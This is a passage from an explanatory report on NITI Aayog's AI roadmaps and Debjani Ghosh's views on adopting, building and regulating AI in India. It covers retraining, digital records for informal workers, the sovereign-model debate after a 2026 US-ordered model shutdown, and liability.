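- It would try to attract researchers from abroad with grants, competitive salaries, a special visa and priority access to computing power. Nearly 44% of India's top AI researchers work in other countries.
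- It would retrain people already in the industry, for example through flexible master's degrees and doctorates that they could take while working.

It would also work with the IndiaAI Mission on shared datasets, models and computing power. The roadmap names no budget for any of this.

The forecast depends most on retraining, which the roadmap covers least. A part-time master's degree may help an experienced engineer, but a first-line support agent probably needs training that is shorter, cheaper and more directly tied to their next job. The roadmap also gives no estimate of how many displaced workers the mission could retrain.

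It is unclear whether the government has adopted the mission. In February 2026, NITI Aayog still described a national AI talent mission as something to come, The Tribune reported. That month's budget gave the IndiaAI Mission 1,000 crore rupees (10 billion rupees) and set up a high-powered panel to study how AI will affect jobs, skills and services, according to Business Today (2026). The 1,000 crore rupees is about half of what the IndiaAI Mission would get each year if its five-year budget were divided equally.

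Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a much larger promise on 15 August 2026, when he said the government would train 10 million young people in AI skills within a year (Xinhua, *India's Modi announces nationwide AI-skilling program on 80th Independence Day*, 2026). That is more than India's technology sector employs. A programme that large could teach many students and office workers to use AI, but it will probably have to rely on short courses, which are unlikely to turn a junior tester into a systems designer.

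Training also remains scattered. A week after Modi's speech, Rediff's *NSDC And AWS Launch Major Cloud And AI Skilling Initiative* (2026) described another scheme, in which the National Skill Development Corporation and Amazon's cloud business plan to teach 150,000 people. NITI Aayog then proposed overhauling skills training, with more apprenticeships and programmes tied to results, according to Business Today's *NITI Aayog calls for overhaul of India’s skilling system* (2026).

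### A digital mission for informal workers

The informal work roadmap, which the hub wrote with the consultancy Deloitte, covers workers who have no formal contract or social security, such as farmers, builders, weavers and carers. They produce about 45% of GDP. The hub looks at how AI and other technologies could raise their incomes, and proposes a national programme called Mission Digital ShramSetu, roughly "digital labour bridge". It doesn't forecast how many informal jobs AI will create or destroy.

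The roadmap traces these workers' problems to four obstacles. Workers cannot prove their experience, so employers and lenders do not trust them. Government websites are full of text and hard to use. Workers have little access to training or market information. They also rely on manual methods and old tools.

Bindu, a 36-year-old home health aide in Rajkot, illustrates the lack of trust. She has years of experience and a basic certificate, but no formal record of her work. She finds clients by word of mouth, and some pay late. Under Digital ShramSetu, her training institute and past employers would issue digitally signed records, which she would keep in a wallet on her phone and show to a new client or a bank. She and the client would then agree on a "smart contract", a program that releases payment when agreed conditions are met. It might pay 30% after the first week, 30% at a halfway review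 and 40% at the end, using location data, her notes and the client's confirmation as proof. The payments would build a credit history, and the completed job would become another record in her wallet.

This could help Bindu a lot. Hardly any of it requires AI, but it does require the client's cooperation. A family that pays late has little reason to sign a contract that makes payment automatic, and a client could still delay her payment by refusing to confirm the work. The roadmap suggests tax and compliance incentives for using such records, which would appeal more to a clinic than to a household.

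AI plays a larger part in the other examples. A carpenter who reads poorly could apply for benefits by speaking to an assistant in his own dialect, and a weaver could ask why her threads keep breaking. These ideas are realistic, since language models already handle speech and everyday questions, although they do worse when people mix Indian languages, according to the Madras paper. The roadmap's plans for agriculture, which employs nearly half of all informal workers, are much less realistic. It describes a smallholder in Odisha with a solar-powered exoskeleton and a swarm of small robots, but its appendix rates farmers' and farm labourers' prospects of adopting new technology as low.

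The income targets are also hard to reconcile with the timetable. The hub wants informal workers' average income to rise from $1,800 a year in 2025 to $5,500 in 2035 and $14,500 in 2047. It plans to write a charter in 2025–26, set up the mission's institutions the year after, run pilots from 2027 to 2029 and expand nationwide only after that. If incomes followed the roadmap's business-as-usual path until 2029, they would then have to grow by about 16% a year to reach the 2035 target.

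### Whether technology can formalise work

The main objection is that workers like Bindu lack legal rights as well as records. Suryamurthy, in *NITI Aayog’s Roadmap Aims to Formalize India’s 490 Million Informal Workers*, reports several versions of it, mostly from unnamed experts. One argued that digital systems cannot formalise work without worker protections and benefits that people keep when they change jobs. Another pointed out that many trades hire through caste, gender or community networks, which vary from place to place, and that planners in Delhi may misunderstand them. Romal Shetty, the head of Deloitte South Asia and a member of the roadmap's expert council, warned that without good financing the tools would never get beyond pilots.

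The hub anticipates much of this in its roadmap. It calls for laws that recognise digital work and protect workers, units in each state to adapt the mission, and pilots in eight to ten states before any national expansion. The prime minister would chair the governing body, which could help settle disputes between ministries. But the hub treats legal reform as an assumption that "must be met" and leaves financing to the charter. It also assumes that hardware costs will fall by about 80% in five years, citing Stanford University's AI Index, though cheaper computing would do little to reduce the cost of an exoskeleton.

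The planned period for writing the charter is over, but there is no clear public sign that it exists. Related government programmes have moved ahead. By August 2026, 318.9 million people had registered on e-Shram, the national database of informal workers, according to *e-Shram Portal Completes Five Years, Over 31.89 Crore Unorganised Workers Registered* (Kanchwala, 2026). That is about 65% of the hub's 490 million, and the mission could use the database to issue work records. But the government began e-Shram in 2021, so it is not a result of the roadmap. Nine states and territories are also launching online labour exchanges for construction workers, as Business Standard's *Centre pushes states to digitise BOCW jobs, welfare, cess collection* (2026) reported in September.

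Social protection has expanded too. The labour minister said it reached 64.3% of the population in 2025, according to ANI's *India's Social Protection Coverage Jumps to 64.3%* (2026). The roadmap's starting figure of 48% is for informal workers only, so comparing the two figures does not show how much progress has been made.

Legal protection is less certain. India abstained in a vote on an International Labour Organization convention for gig workers, such as delivery riders who find jobs through an app. The member of parliament Shashi Tharoor called the abstention a "national disgrace" and said India's employers and workers had both voted in favour, according to Hindustan Times' *‘National disgrace’* (2026). Gig workers already have much of what Digital ShramSetu would give Bindu, including a digital record of every job and automatic payment, but they lack many of the protections of formal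 employment.

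## What does Ghosh say about adopting, building and regulating AI?

Ghosh wants India to spread AI to nearly everyone while also building its own. She firmly defended building Indian AI in July 2026, three months after asking senior officials why India would want its own model at all. On regulation, she promoted voluntary guidance for companies while at Nasscom. Since then she has talked about trust, shared standards and recovering quickly from attacks.

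### Invisible AI

Ghosh thinks people should barely notice a good AI product. In Singh and Ghosh, the Carnegie India interview published on 2 July 2026, she said that "the best AI is the AI that is invisible". The transcript is machine-made, so her exact words may differ slightly. She wants AI to follow the example of Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, which moves money instantly between bank accounts. Indians call shared systems like these digital public infrastructure, and most of their users don't know how they work.

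She draws lessons from how they were designed. The designers began with a problem that ordinary people cared about, rather than building something sophisticated and simplifying it for villages later. They kept the design simple, using QR codes because anyone with a phone could scan one without training. They also built only the minimum of shared "rails" and left companies to create the apps. For AI, such a rail might be a common speech service in Indian languages that banks, clinics and farm advisers could build on. Ghosh adds that farmers should not have to change their routines to use AI, though they would need a good connection and enough knowledge to use it safely.

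Ghosh talked about adoption in April, in a lecture to senior civil servants at their training academy in Mussoorie. According to Anand S, in *The Decade That Will Decide Everything*, she told them that India was the biggest market for ChatGPT but that the gains would come from building AI into the daily work of banks, hospitals and logistics firms. She also wanted the government to use AI to predict problems, not just to analyse past ones. One method is a "digital twin", a simulation of a real system. Engineers in Singapore use one of the power grid to find weak points before they fail.

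Later that month Ghosh and V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, argued in the newspaper Mint that countries would increasingly lead in AI through "diffusion at scale", meaning widespread use. They warned that fragmented governance, datasets locked inside departments and weak local delivery could hold India back, according to The Goan's *India's AI pivot* (2026).

### How AI differs from Aadhaar and UPI

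Starting with the user's problem is good advice for almost any product. The comparison with Aadhaar and UPI is weaker for errors and running costs.

When a UPI payment fails, the shopkeeper and the customer usually find out within seconds. When Aadhaar cannot match a labourer's worn fingerprints, the labourer also knows that something has gone wrong. But if an AI assistant gives a farmer the wrong pesticide dose in fluent Odia, he may not find out until the crop dies. The better the assistant fits into his routine, the less likely he is to question it.

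Ghosh asked in the interview how people can trust AI that runs invisibly through their work, but did not answer. In her "human sandwich" model of office work, a person checks what AI produces. A farmer alone with his phone has to do that checking himself, often without the expertise. Hiding how AI works from users is much safer than hiding its decisions from them. A borrower, for example, doesn't need to understand a credit model, but he does need to know that a model turned him down and whom he can ask to review the decision.

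AI also costs more to run, because every answer uses chips and electricity, while a payment needs very little computing. Suppose a spoken conversation with an assistant costs half a rupee, or about half a US cent. If 500 million people had one such conversation a day, the cost would be about 91 billion rupees a year, nearly as much as the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Prices will probably fall, but people may also use AI more as it improves.

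Open Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about physical limits. It cites World Bank figures showing that India had about 3% of the world's data centres in June 2025, while high-income countries had 73%. The magazine argues that India should treat AI "less like software and more like infrastructure" and make successful projects cheaper to copy. This supports Ghosh's idea of shared rails, since a common speech model would save each state from paying for its own. But the government would have to keep funding the rails for as long as people used them.

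### The Global AI Impact Commons

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Harvard's Ash Center described diffusion, or spreading the use of AI, as India's answer to US and Chinese dominance in the field's main areas. Ghosh co-chaired the summit's working group on economic growth and social good, with the Netherlands and Indonesia. The group produced the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary online collection of AI projects that other countries can copy. It opened with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries, on subjects from farming to the courts.

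Ghosh said the group's members soon found that they meant different things by "impact". Without a shared definition, she said, someone could run a pilot and call that impact. She wanted the word to refer to a specific result in people's lives, such as a better livelihood or more years in good health. The group began to describe these dimensions of impact, and turned away many submissions because they showed an innovation but no evidence that anyone had benefited.

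This useful distinction makes the Commons more selective than a simple list of projects. But Ghosh measures the Commons' success by how many countries copy its stories and how many contribute new ones. Thirty countries could copy a tutoring app that taught children nothing, and the Commons would do well by those measures. It also collects only successes, like the hub's repository of Indian cases.

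*An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026) argues that India needs to measure AI's impact properly and points to independent evaluation. If the Commons required such an evaluation before listing a project, it would probably have far fewer than 80 stories, but countries could rely on them more.

### Why Ghosh wants India to build AI

Ghosh has linked technology to national power since at least 2025. That April, she told the Carnegie Global Tech Summit that India should pick key supply chains, invest heavily in research on them, and make cheap clean energy a strategic advantage, as ANI (2025) reported. In September, when she launched the growth roadmap, she said that a country's influence would depend less on its economy, army or oil and more on "control of technology". Countries that secured the supply chains for AI and semiconductors early would also set the world's standards,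 according to ANI's *Technology will decide economic leadership and a nation's power* (2025).

She applied this to AI models in the July 2026 interview. When the interviewer suggested that India's advantage lay in using AI widely, Ghosh called the choice between research and diffusion "the wrong debate" and said India must do both. She said she had published an article on the question that morning.

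She argues first that India has a great deal of data, but if foreign companies turn it into AI, Indians will have to buy the result back. She also wants AI that reflects Indian culture and values, so that future generations do not lose them. Her third argument is about security: once hospitals, schools, industry and government all rely on imported AI, a supplier could cut it off in a crisis. She was "dead against" diffusion unless India had its own means of controlling what it was spreading.

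### The June 2026 shutdown

The third argument had just become much more concrete. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*.

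Ghosh did not mention the order in the interview. She said she hoped a cut-off would never happen, so she may have recorded the conversation before 12 June. The order may therefore not have prompted her argument.

It did affect the wider debate. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, roughly 25 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual funding. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reported that the government had also started work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

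### "Why do we want a sovereign model?"

Ghosh seemed to take a different view in her April lecture. According to Anand, she said it didn't matter which model a system used, asked "Why do we want a sovereign model?" and answered that sovereignty belonged "at the data layer". In other words, India should control its data and could run other people's models on it.

Anand's notes are one listener's account and contain at least one slip, describing Ghosh as a former president of a semiconductor association instead of Nasscom. She may also have meant something narrower, for example that a ministry buying software should not insist on an Indian model. In the same lecture, she said countries needed strength across energy, computing, models and applications. Still, if the quotation is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with her statement in July that without frontier research India would be spreading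 imported intelligence. Even a country that owns all its data can lose access to the model it uses to analyze them.

### The case for using models made elsewhere

In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the shutdown. A competitive Indian model would need far more computing power than India has, as well as a chip industry that would take many years to develop. Trying to catch up would divert money and attention from what India does well, which is turning AI into cheap, practical products. Yadav cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. In his view, AI companies need the Indian market as much as India needs their models, and India should use that to bargain for reliable access.

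Spending figures support him. The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) compares the IndiaAI Mission's $1.2 billion over five years with the $91 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on capital investment in 2025. Alphabet spent almost 400 times as much per year. The think tank recommends open-source models, practical uses and wide adoption instead of an entirely Indian system.

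Ghosh replies that dependence is too dangerous to accept, whatever it costs to avoid. In April, when an official asked whether India should wait to see which technologies won, she said that waiting would keep Indians as consumers. She advised officials with limited budgets to pick five things and "go all in". But when her July interviewer asked where she would put the next wave of AI investment, she answered "across the stack". A finance ministry would find that advice difficult to follow, because it leaves open what India should give up to pay for frontier research.

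Yadav's bargaining argument also has a weakness. India was already Anthropic's second-largest market in June, but this did not protect Indian users, because the decision came from Washington. A large market gives India influence over companies, but less over a government worried about security. India may have more influence if it makes something other countries need. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, draws a related lesson from semiconductors and urges India to ask what the world needs, not only what it can build on foreign infrastructure.

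Home-built models would not make India independent either. American firms supplied all 38,000 of the IndiaAI Mission's graphics processors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In April, Ghosh described a chip supply chain that runs through the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and China, and said sovereignty would require "trusted alliances". But if exports stopped, a chip already in an Indian data centre would normally keep working, while a company can shut off an online model overnight.

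The same is true of an open model that Indian engineers have downloaded. During the shutdown, the AI start-up Lindy moved everything it had been running on Anthropic's Claude models to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. India could protect itself fairly cheaply against short interruptions by keeping such models on its own machines and requiring hospitals and ministries to practise switching to them. But it would still rely on foreign labs, many of them Chinese, to keep releasing good models, so it also needs people who can train models themselves.

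That does not have to mean matching the largest American models. Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (2026) describes a disagreement between Vivek Wadhwa, who expects growth to come from smaller, specialised models, and Vinod Dham, who thinks India must first master foundation models, the large, general models that others build on. India could do some of both by training medium-sized models to gain expertise and adapting them for particular uses. The IndiaAI Mission has begun producing its own models, including the recently unveiled Chariot-1 series, according to Lan's *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

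Foreign AI is moving further into public services. Anthropic plans a laboratory in India whose first projects could include government portals, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reported on 3 December. Ghosh uses foreign AI herself, and named Claude when asked which AI application she used most.

### Safety and regulation

At Nasscom, Ghosh treated responsible AI largely as something for the industry to organise. The World Economic Forum's *Debjani Ghosh*, a profile written while she led Nasscom, credits her with making a Responsible AI Resource Kit a priority. Nasscom developed the kit with companies to encourage good practice, and presented trust as a competitive advantage. That gives a firm a reason to look after its customers, but less protection to people who never chose the product, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software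 rejects.

Her statements since joining NITI Aayog are broader. In April 2025 she called for a framework centred on human and planetary wellbeing. In July 2026 she said that invisible AI "has to be safe". Later that month she lectured on technology trends at a government institute for science policy, and the institute also released a report on human-centred AI, according to Odisha Diary's *CSIR-NIScPR Released Technical Report on Human-Centered AI and Hosted Distinguished Lecture* (2026). On 17 November she told an audience in New Delhi that leaders in the age of AI should think about "the benefit of citizens", IANS reported.

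Ghosh was more specific in the April lecture, where she said she had stopped using the word "cybersecurity" because governments could no longer prevent every attack, and that they should concentrate on resilience, or how fast they recover. She also asked the officials how many of them bought technology according to their own department's standards, and they all raised their hands. She told them this stopped systems from working together and made them far more vulnerable. Common procurement standards are one of the few safety measures her audience could introduce without a new law.

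Resilience makes sense for power grids and payment systems, which engineers can restore from backups, but it works less well for irreversible harms. In the same lecture, Ghosh warned that biological weapons were the future of warfare and that India needed to think about the danger now. A country cannot bring back people killed by an engineered disease, so prevention has to come first for that risk. Preventive measures could include controls on who can order dangerous DNA sequences and tests of what AI models will help users do.

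Ghosh takes no position in Anand's notes or the July interview on a binding AI law, or on who should pay when AI causes harm. In its growth roadmap, the hub does propose that outside auditors check banks' high-risk AI systems.

India's national policy also leans towards voluntary measures. The IT ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and do not recommend a separate AI act for now. By September 2026, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) had urged the government to go further and use legislation to shape AI safety, both for India's benefit and as an example to other emerging economies.

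Ghosh's plans for adoption make liability a more pressing question. Suppose a state health department offers an assistant that a start-up built on an American model, and the assistant tells a patient to take the wrong dose. The department, the start-up and the model's developer could each blame the others. Existing consumer and negligence law may eventually settle such a case, but a patient who didn't know that AI was involved would struggle to bring one.
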